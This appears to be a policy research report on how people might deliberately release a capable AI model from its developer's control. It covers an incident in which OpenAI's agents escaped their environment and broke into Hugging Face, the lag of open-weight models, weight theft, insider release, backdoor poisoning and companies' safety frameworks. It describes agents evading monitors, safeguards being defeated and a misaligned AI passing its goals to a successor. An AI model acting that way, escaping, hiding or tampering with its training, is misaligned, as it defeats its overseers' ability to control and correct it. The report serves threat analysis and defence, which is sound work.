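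Some of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge the incident. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged earlier, in the company's research environment, more than two months before the breach. It also reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

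The incident changes estimates of what agents could do in a deliberate release more than estimates of who would want to use them. The agents found an unknown flaw, worked together in large numbers and broke into a technology company, which was far beyond ChaosGPT's abilities. They did this without malicious instructions or an outside accomplice. Someone with a similar model who wanted to do harm could have told the agents to run the destructive commands for real. OpenAI seems to share this concern, since its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that threat actors may adopt collectives of autonomous attacking agents.

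However, the agents did not have to support themselves, because OpenAI supplied the computing power. The company could cut it off once it understood what was happening, so by this report's test it had lost track of its agents but had not permanently lost control of them. The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape their own environment and break into other systems, but much weaker evidence that they could pay for themselves and stay hidden for months. Models did worst at these later steps in the institute's tests.

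### Whether defenders would win

An escaped AI would face companies and governments with far more computing power and usually better models. It would have to pay for every hour it ran, while its opponents could use thousands of times as many processors to look for it. They could also fix the flaws it exploited, freeze its money and arrest its helpers. Unless it could improve itself, it would fall further behind each month as developers released stronger models.

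The usual reply is that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. This describes breaking in quite well. At Hugging Face, thousands of the agents' actions failed with almost no consequence for them, and the few that worked were enough. An attacker who loses little by failing can keep trying, and so does not need to be better than the defender on average.

The reply works less well for staying hidden, because a hidden copy has to avoid detection every day. If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of finding it on any given day, it has about a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.99³⁶⁵). But if a hundred copies hide independently, the chance that at least one lasts the year is about 92 per cent. Defenders can lower that chance by using one discovery to find other copies, for instance if cloud companies share what they learn from the first.

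To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to succeed many times in a row against people who by then knew something was wrong. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common self-supporting agents become but not whether they exist, and that even a few could do disproportionate harm, as early malware did. The malware comparison also partly weakens their argument, since the old computer worms that still circulate do little damage now that defenders have fixed the flaws they exploit.

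But defenders do not always use their advantages. OpenAI had some of the best models in the world, ran the agents on its own systems and could read their messages. It still missed warning signs that, as it later admitted, could have triggered an earlier response. Hospitals and water companies have far fewer of these advantages, and a rogue agent could choose the weakest target. The strength of the best-defended company is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an escaped AI could do in its first weeks.

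The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn that a capability exists and when malicious people can use it cheaply. Strong safeguards on the leading models lengthen that period, and defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws with the same models. Since freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months, a person who released one would usually be sending it against defences that had already faced stronger models.

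The defenders' argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that an older model with one human helper could cause a world-ending catastrophe, but much less reason to doubt that it could cause months of fraud, break-ins and damaged services. The argument also assumes that the escaped model is weaker than the defenders' models, which would not be true of a frontier model that an insider or a thief had taken before its developer released it.

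## Open-weight models, theft and insiders: how such an actor could get a capable model

To take an AI out of its developer's control, a person needs a copy of its weights. They could download one, steal one, or get one from inside the company that made it. An ordinary account is easier to get than a copy of the weights, but the model stays on the company's computers.

| Route | Who could use it | Cost | Main obstacles |
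|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anyone with a bank card | Up to a few hundred dollars a month | Refusals, monitoring, and a company that can switch the model off |
| Open-weight download | Anyone able to run a large server | Nothing for the model, thousands of dollars a month for hardware | The model is months behind the best |
| Theft | Professional hackers and states | Up to about $1 million for a criminal group | The company's security |
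| Insider release | A small number of employees | Little money, but a career and perhaps years in prison | Colleagues, logs and access rules |

### Ordinary accounts

Boko Haram and Gavalas both reached AI models through accounts, and a skilled person can often get past the safeguards on an account. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

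Companies are also checking more carefully who uses their most dangerous models. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model for security professionals, to a limited number of customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the company added identity requirements and monitoring. The article also says the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

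An account may be more useful for building or stealing something else. An agent can write software and manage a server for its user. A rival developer can train a model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected the Chinese company Z.ai of doing this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Z.ai did not respond, and the suspicion is unproven. If it is right, a developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights.

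### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure open models' lag by finding a closed model with a similar test score and counting the months between the two releases. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was about the same size as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

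The main source on hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which estimates that leading open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

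The long attack is still the better guide for someone who wants to release an agent, because the agent would have to work for weeks without help. None of these tests measures whether an AI could survive on its own, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

The studies also disagree on whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In October 2026 it put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, according to its *Open-weight models*. These estimates come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend in either direction.

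How far open models appear to trail closed ones depends heavily on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat GLM-5.2, produced a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) in none of 41 cases, while the best closed models managed 20. But in tests by the company Vals, DeepSeek's model completed 73 per cent of hacking tasks and OpenAI's best restricted model 81 per cent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some companies that host open models may run them badly,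 which would make the gap look larger than it is.

### Why safeguards do not survive a download

Classifiers, account monitoring and bans work only on requests that pass through the company's computers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy sends it requests directly, and nobody else sees them.

Refusal training, by contrast, teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, which anyone who has them can change. Further training can weaken refusals, and AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Betley and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of further training could also turn a helpful model hostile.

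Some of these models refuse little even without modification. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the unmodified model refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

A company that finds a weakness in a closed model can fix it for every user the same day. Z.ai can publish a safer version of its open-weight model GLM-5.2, but it cannot make people delete copies of the old version that they have already downloaded.

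In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects these features to attract terrorists, who can run open models on fairly simple devices and adapt them without a company watching. He led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and acknowledges a commercial interest in the subject, because he co-founded a firm that sells safety tools to AI companies. His main worry is armed drones that choose their own targets, which is still misuse of a weapon rather than the release of a misaligned AI. But he recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was neglecting social media, and three years later the group was using it in earnest. The reliance on accounts that Juelich's interviews found among terrorists may not last either.

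### The computing power it takes

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind, 2026, in *Alert*). CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up 744 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. CAISI used data-centre processors, including Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights would take at least six H200s, and cloud companies commonly rent them in servers of eight. At an assumed price of $3 per processor per hour, a server would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month.

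Aum Shinrikyo could have paid that for decades, and a well-paid engineer could pay it for a few months. Bartkus probably could not have paid it. An escaped copy would need the same kind of hardware, which would make it easier to find than a program that runs on any laptop.

However, in August 2025 Epoch found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems of a year earlier or less. If that pattern continues, someone who can't afford a server will be able to run a model as capable as today's best within about a year.

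### A dated example: from September 2026 to spring 2027

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described how the model and its successor broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had left no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

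If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one could match GPT-6 Astra's performance between January and April 2027. Defenders who learned of the result in December would have only about one to four months to prepare, because the model had been released three months earlier. A comparable model that runs on a gaming computer might follow by September 2027, according to Epoch's older estimate.

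AISI warned in July that past lags don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If the gap were eight months, twice Epoch's average, the date would move to May 2027. The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

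Defenders have to use the time to get fixes installed as well as to find flaws. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, so the delay before users install the fix has become more dangerous.

### The dispute over open weights

Most people who download these models have ordinary reasons. According to AISI, an organisation can keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work, and rely on a system that no provider can change or withdraw. Safety researchers need access to weights for some experiments. Betley and colleagues reproduced their finding in an open model, which other laboratories could then examine.

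Countries without a leading AI company also gain from open models, because they can run one in their own hospitals and ministries, and no foreign company or government can cut off the service. In a foreword to Bengio's second report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called responsible openness of AI models essential.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Some security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's defensive programme leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. In the Vals test, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with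 OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a difference that would matter to a small charity checking its own network.

Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August 2026 that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so he has a commercial reason to say this. AISI has no such interest, and it also considers the risk persistent and irreversible.

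By October, some supporters of open models were having doubts. After a wave of serious software flaws became public, the researcher Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* But he also thought that more people were working to repair the internet's software, and that the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working".

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights so that others can test it first. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is short for a decision nobody can reverse, but the approach is sound. Governments could press for such tests, although The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework did not cover open models. Fishman also proposes making it a crime to deliberately adapt a model for violence,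 and having companies that host open models watch for abuse. He concedes that this won't stop terrorists who run models on their own machines.

Open models are the only capable models that someone planning a deliberate release could obtain without deception or theft. This is a good reason for developers to test whether each new open model can survive on its own before they publish it. It does little to justify opposing open models in general, because no available model has shown that ability and open models already provide benefits.

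Someone attached to an open-weight model has no need to steal it to save it from being retired, because thousands of people may already have copies. GPT-4o's admirers campaigned because OpenAI could take the model away.

### Stealing the weights of a closed model

Someone who stole a frontier model would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, is the standard work on preventing such theft. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and sorts attackers into five levels by the resources behind a single operation.

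| Level | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
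| 5 | The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each of the five security levels corresponds to an attacker level. A company at security level 3 can probably stop most attacks by attackers at level 3 or below, but not a determined intelligence agency. In 2024 the RAND researchers judged that security level 5 was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from governments to reach it.

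RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" puts well-resourced terrorist organisations at level 3. Lone attackers such as Bartkus and most small sects would be at level 1, or level 2 if they had a professional hacker's skills. Boko Haram could probably find the money for a level 3 operation, but Juelich's interviewees described people who needed foreign trainers to manage chatbot accounts.

Aum Shinrikyo is harder to classify. It had far more than $1 million, but its biological programme achieved little because the group lacked the skill. Its members were better at computing. In 2000 Japanese police discovered that companies linked to the group had written software for government bodies, including the Defence Agency, often as subcontractors. A sect with a good software business might get into an AI company as a supplier instead of having to attack it from outside.

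AI may also help attackers reach a higher level on RAND's scale. The levels depend on how many people and months an attacker has, and an agent that can spend 15 hours breaking into a network for $168 replaces some of both. The simulated network Zero Energy imitated a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike a real AI laboratory, it had no staff watching for intruders, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, security that kept out ten professionals in 2024 may not keep out the same number using a 2026 model.

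Companies reveal little that would let outsiders check their security level. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This roughly corresponds to RAND's third level, but the comparison relies on Anthropic's own description. In July 2026 OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing, which is a worrying sign about its internal monitoring. Containing agents is a different problem from guarding weights, but both depend on someone spotting unusual activity in time.

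If someone stole a model, its owner would know exactly what was missing, and a government might treat the theft as an attack by a foreign state. A group that could survive their response would probably have other uses for the model than setting it free.

### Release by an insider

The idea that someone who works with an AI might set it free predates today's capable chatbots. In a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the researcher Kaj Sotala listed reasons why people might voluntarily release a confined AI. They might want a competitive advantage, trust the AI too much, or be desperate. They might also have moral reasons. For example, a designer could come to see the AI as something like a child and think it deserved to act freely. Sotala did not estimate how likely these scenarios were.

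Unlike an outsider, an insider with successionist beliefs or a sense of duty towards a model knows which model is most capable, where the company keeps it and which alarms to avoid. The insider may not need to take a copy, because an engineer who gave an agent extra permissions and left it running could cause a loss of control on the company's own hardware.

The usual defence is to stop anyone from accessing the weights alone. In 2025, Anthropic's measures included requiring two people to authorise access. As an invented example, suppose 200 employees could each copy a model, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one did would be about 2 per cent. If copying took two willing people, there would be 19,900 possible pairs, each with a one-in-100-million chance, and the total would fall to about 0.02 per cent. In practice, the rule helps less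 than this, because people with unusual beliefs tend to find one another and a busy colleague may approve a request without asking what it is for.

Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. A model the size of GLM-5.2 would take about ten minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. At one megabyte a second it would take more than eight days, which gives a security team time to notice. But Anthropic had narrowed its security standard the same month so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which suggests the company did not think it could reliably stop them.

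Someone inside a company could also change a model without stealing it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, discuss attackers, including insiders and terrorist organisations, who tamper with training so that a model secretly serves them. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found that 250 planted documents could give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. The most serious attack would produce a model that schemes for its attacker in every situation, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable of this. An omnicidal employee who achieved it would not need to steal the model, because the company would deploy it for him. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect insider threats. They consider these defences significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will lead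 companies to fund them.

Nobody has publicly reported a case of an employee releasing a frontier model for the model's own sake or to cause a catastrophe. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed the company's LaMDA model was sentient, went to a newspaper instead. Companies might keep an attempt quiet, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

Weights have leaked for more ordinary reasons. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted it online. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked an older model made by the French company Mistral, apparently out of enthusiasm. That year, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. None of these people seems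 to have wanted to free an AI, but each got past controls that a sympathiser would also face.

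## How laboratories, researchers and governments classify these actors

A company's defences depend partly on whom it expects to attack. Since at least 2016, researchers have listed the kinds of people who might misuse or release a dangerous AI, and the leading AI companies now publish frameworks that set out which risks they test for and how they plan to respond. These documents differ on who the dangerous people are, what they want and what resources they have. They also differ on whether deliberate release counts as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, which affects the defences companies build.

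### The list from 2016

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) asked who might build a malevolent AI on purpose. They borrowed their approach from computer security, where researchers publish attacks so that defenders can prepare, but left out details that would help an attacker.

"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" lists eleven kinds of actor and describes the list as far from comprehensive. Militaries, governments and corporations seek dominance, villains want to take over the world, hackers want to steal or destroy, and criminals want a machine to take the risk and the blame for them. Doomsday cults want to end the world, some depressed people might want an AI to kill them, and psychopaths want to be remembered in history. The list also includes people who skip precautions while trying to prove that AI is safe, and unethical safety researchers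 who build a dangerous AI to keep their funding.

Most of these people would want an AI that obeys them. A general or a thief has no use for one that doesn't, and a psychopath who wants to be remembered needs other people to survive. A person who wants to die has no need to endanger anyone else. Doomsday cults are the best fit for deliberate release, although Aum Shinrikyo expected to rule the world afterwards. Nobody on the list wants AI to succeed humanity or to be free, even though Moravec had welcomed the prospect of succession in *Mind Children*, published 28 years before the list.

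Pistono and Yampolskiy suggest that expert boards should review research proposals. They also argue that secret, closed-source development helps a malevolent builder hide, and they praise the then newly founded OpenAI as a promising step. They concede that open code could let people with little skill turn a safe AI into a dangerous one, and that they don't know how to prevent this. Most later writers worry more about open models than about secret ones.

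### Four groups who might unleash an AI

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, sorted catastrophic risks by cause into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in organisations, and rogue AIs. They put the release of AI agents under malicious use. But they also argue that a released agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm people, so this category includes some people who release agents and mean well.

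Hendrycks and his co-authors describe **accelerationists** as people who want AI development to go as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. They call this sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology executives. Their evidence is remarks by Larry Page, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, but three people's remarks can't show how common a belief is. The remarks are also mostly about AI becoming humanity's successor, whereas many people who want fast progress just want better products.

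The next group is **people who want to cause harm**. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 per cent of the population, which would be about 240 million people worldwide. The figure depends heavily on the definition. A 2021 review of prevalence studies by Sanz-García and colleagues put psychopathy at 4.5 per cent of adults across all the tests it covered, but at 1.2 per cent on the test specialists respect most.

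Even an exact figure would be little help in judging the risk of deliberate release, because psychopathy consists of traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, and many people with these traits look after their own interests, including staying alive. The invented calculation earlier in this report assumed that one person in ten million wants humanity dead. If they were all psychopaths, they would still make up only one in 300,000 of the 3 per cent.

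Hendrycks and his co-authors add that apparently stable people sometimes suddenly start shooting or plant a bomb. That shows how hard violence is to predict, but Bartkus prepared for months, and a sudden impulse is a poor match for a project that requires a capable model, a server and probably weeks of work.

The 2023 list also includes **workers who lose their livelihoods to automation** and want to retaliate. It cites no case of this and presents it as a prediction. Like anti-technology extremists, such workers would have more reason to attack a data centre than to set an AI free, unless they were so angry at society that they no longer cared what happened to it.

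Their forecast about **people attached to chatbots** has held up best. They expected users to bond emotionally with AI companions and some to demand rights or autonomy for the companions. Within three years, users were campaigning to save GPT-4o, and Gavalas had allegedly tried to free Gemini, though none of them had the means to release a model.

To counter malicious use, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose restricting access to the most dangerous systems, checking who the customers are, detecting unusual behaviour and making developers legally liable for what their AIs do. Liability suits this problem because the company that supplied the model fears a lawsuit and can act in advance, even if the attacker expects to die and has no such fear.

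They also warn that governments could overreact with intense surveillance, which could lead to a regime that nobody can remove. Their own list illustrates the danger, because a government that used it to decide whom to watch would have to include psychopaths, laid-off workers and people who are fond of a chatbot.

### Insiders, terrorists and the AI itself

Two years later, Hendrycks instead classified deliberate release as a form of loss of control. He did so in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They write that people could lose control gradually as they come to depend on AI, by accident when automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards, or because one person releases a capable agent without safeguards. They discuss terrorism separately, under biological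 weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

They claim that one such individual is enough, but this overlooks two of the five conditions for directed loss of control, namely that the AI must persist and that defenders must fail.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is more useful on insiders. It distinguishes employees who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have access to technology from people who believe that AIs themselves should be free. These motives lead to different acts, because the first group wants many people to have and use copies, while the second wants the AI to have no user at all. Either could put a model beyond its developer's control. As evidence that some people hold the second belief, the paper quotes Sutton and an investor who called AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable", but neither quotation shows how many employees with access to a model's weights agree.

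They want AI companies to protect model weights against well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders, but not against the most capable states. They argue that keeping out a superpower would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers on whom American laboratories depend. They would give as few employees as possible access to the weights, let companies vet job applicants more thoroughly, and have governments share information about dismissed employees judged to be high security risks.

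The authors also want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, to stop rogue actors from smuggling them. This would hinder a terrorist group that wanted its own data centre. But a model like GLM-5.2 needs only one server, and tracking chips would do much less to stop an accomplice from lawfully renting one from a cloud company.

Banerjee and Aarne compare four threat actors who might secretly tamper with a model, looking at their motive, skill, resources and access. They consider states the most likely to try. They rate insiders as moderately likely, whether a foreign government has recruited them or they act from ideology or a grievance. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access.

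They think terrorists are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because small budgets and limited skills would restrict them to crude methods such as planting bad data on public websites. The terrorists they describe want to advance a political cause, hold territory or survive American military operations, and they fear retaliation. This entry therefore doesn't cover omnicidal actors, who have no organisation to protect and may not plan to survive.

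The fourth threat actor is a misaligned AI agent, which might interfere with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably can't do this but later ones may. Developers could respond by retraining the model or shutting it down. Banerjee and Aarne list the AI beside human attackers, which makes it easier to imagine the two working together, but they assess each actor separately. An AI sympathiser inside a company would combine two of the actors on their list, with the employee supplying access and the model supplying skill and persistence. A company that estimated the danger from each on its own could underestimate what they could do together.

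### What the companies' frameworks cover

The companies organise their frameworks mainly around what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, begins with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

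Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record by ConductAtlas, the threshold had previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, despite the help the model could give well-resourced attackers. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

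Both thresholds concern people who want a weapon. Two others come closer to deliberate release. One covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that could commit sabotage if somebody directed them towards it, "either deliberately or inadvertently". The sabotage must make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The word "deliberately" covers a person who gives the AI its harmful goal. But Anthropic has in mind a system working inside an AI company or a government, so the threshold would not cover an escaped copy on a rented server.

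The other threshold is AI that can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also show that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident. These recommendations would cover an omnicidal engineer, but they are meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. A model might also be able to survive on its own well before it could replace every researcher at Anthropic.

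In May 2025, Anthropic changed its existing security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously made an explicit exception only for highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. It addresses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act.

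OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It suggests that misalignment, deception or self-improvement could cause this, and does not mention anyone who wants it to happen. Still, the definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls, regardless of who told it to. OpenAI also grades models on abilities that a deliberate release would require. A model at the highest of three tiers can work alone for long periods, hide from monitors and gather resources while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

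The EU Code lists the same four risks and also traces loss of control to the model, for example to deception or resistance to changes in its goals. Elsewhere, it calls for developers to consider how many malicious people might misuse a model, how capable they are and what motivates them, and to protect against insiders. A company could assess deliberate release under these provisions, but it would have to identify that possibility on its own.

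OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version after its agents broke out of a test (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

Google DeepMind (2025) distinguishes misuse, in which threat actors use a deployed or stolen model's capabilities to cause harm, from deceptive alignment, in which an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. Someone who steals a model and frees it for the model's own sake does not quite fit either definition, because he does not intend to use it for harm and the system may be doing only what he told it to do. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research. The newsletter article *Google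 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version combined misalignment and AI research into one area of risk, and criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's thresholds, OpenAI's governance framework and Google DeepMind's two definitions do not mention people who want AI to be free of human control. This may be because the researchers who do mention them have given the companies little evidence that such people work there.

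### MI5's two warnings

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in his annual speech on threats in October 2025 that terrorists were using AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets. He said hostile states were using it to interfere in elections and improve their cyberattacks. He also discussed autonomous AI systems that might one day evade human oversight. He stressed that he was not predicting a Hollywood scenario, but said it would be reckless to ignore the harm such systems could do, even without intending to.

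The speech shows that MI5, which deals mainly with spies and terrorists, had begun to think about AI that acts on its own. But McCallum treated terrorists who use AI and AI that escapes control as separate problems, and did not describe anyone who might deliberately release such an AI. The UK government's 2023 paper had described such a person two years earlier. MI5 may have assessed the possibility in secret, so the speech is weak evidence of how likely it considers a deliberate release.

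### Misuse or loss of control

The table compares the documents. The last column shows where a deliberate release would most naturally belong in each.

| | Who, and why | Resources | Harm | Main measures | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016 | States, firms and criminals seeking power or money; cults; people seeking fame or death | Vary widely | Up to human extinction | Review boards, open code | Malicious design |
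| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Accelerationists, people who want to harm, displaced workers, people attached to chatbots | A powerful AI | Mass destruction | Restricted access, detection, liability | Malicious use |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Rogue actors; insiders who want AI to be open or free | One person may be enough | Permanent loss of control | Chip tracking, secure weights, safeguards | Loss of control |
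| Banerjee and Aarne, 2026 | States, insiders, terrorists, misaligned AIs | From small budgets to almost no limit | Sabotaged or secretly disloyal models | Security, audits, monitoring | Tampering, if someone alters the model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Weapon-makers, malicious insiders | From a science degree to millions of dollars | Mass-casualty weapons, sabotage | Filters, security, monitoring of staff and AI | Partly insider risk, partly misalignment |
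| OpenAI, 2026 | Malicious users; nobody named for loss of control | From novices to experts | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Capability tests, insider monitoring | Loss of control, judged by the result |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threat actors; AI that undermines control | Deployed or stolen models | Severe harm | Safeguards, internal safety reviews | Unclear |

Both editions of the international report avoid the problem by treating directed loss of control separately, but companies don't organise their tests around that report. Suppose a company has one team for misuse and another for misalignment. The misuse team checks whether a stranger could get help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and builds filters for such requests. Those filters may miss someone who tells an agent to earn money, keep running and ignore later orders, because that person isn't asking for help with a weapon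 or a cyberattack.

Meanwhile, the misalignment team watches for signs that the model would try to escape. If it makes no attempt in 10,000 test runs, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.03 per cent. That would be reassuring about accidents, but it would not apply to a copy that somebody had retrained to escape. Even if both teams did excellent work, the company would still not know what happens when a person wants the model to get out and the model cooperates.

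The gap could widen as models improve. Anthropic expects early arguments that a model won't commit catastrophic sabotage to rely heavily on the model's lack of ability. Once that becomes hard to show, developers will probably add evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage people. A lack of ability protects against any actor, but someone could remove this second protection by changing the model's inclinations, as Betley and colleagues did by accident.

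Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it works only if the operator wants to use it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, in which an organisation limits what a model can do, isolates it and checks its actions as it works, in case someone has corrupted it. These methods work well against an insider who has secretly given a model a harmful goal, because nobody needs to know about the tampering. But someone who has taken a copy of a model in order to free it would not want to use them.

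The label can also affect how a company responds. Misuse teams often close the offender's account, which works as long as the model remains on the company's computers. If the offender has helped an agent start a copy elsewhere, the company has to find the copy, freeze its money and warn whoever hosts it. Treating the case as ordinary misuse could waste the first few days, when there are the fewest copies to find.

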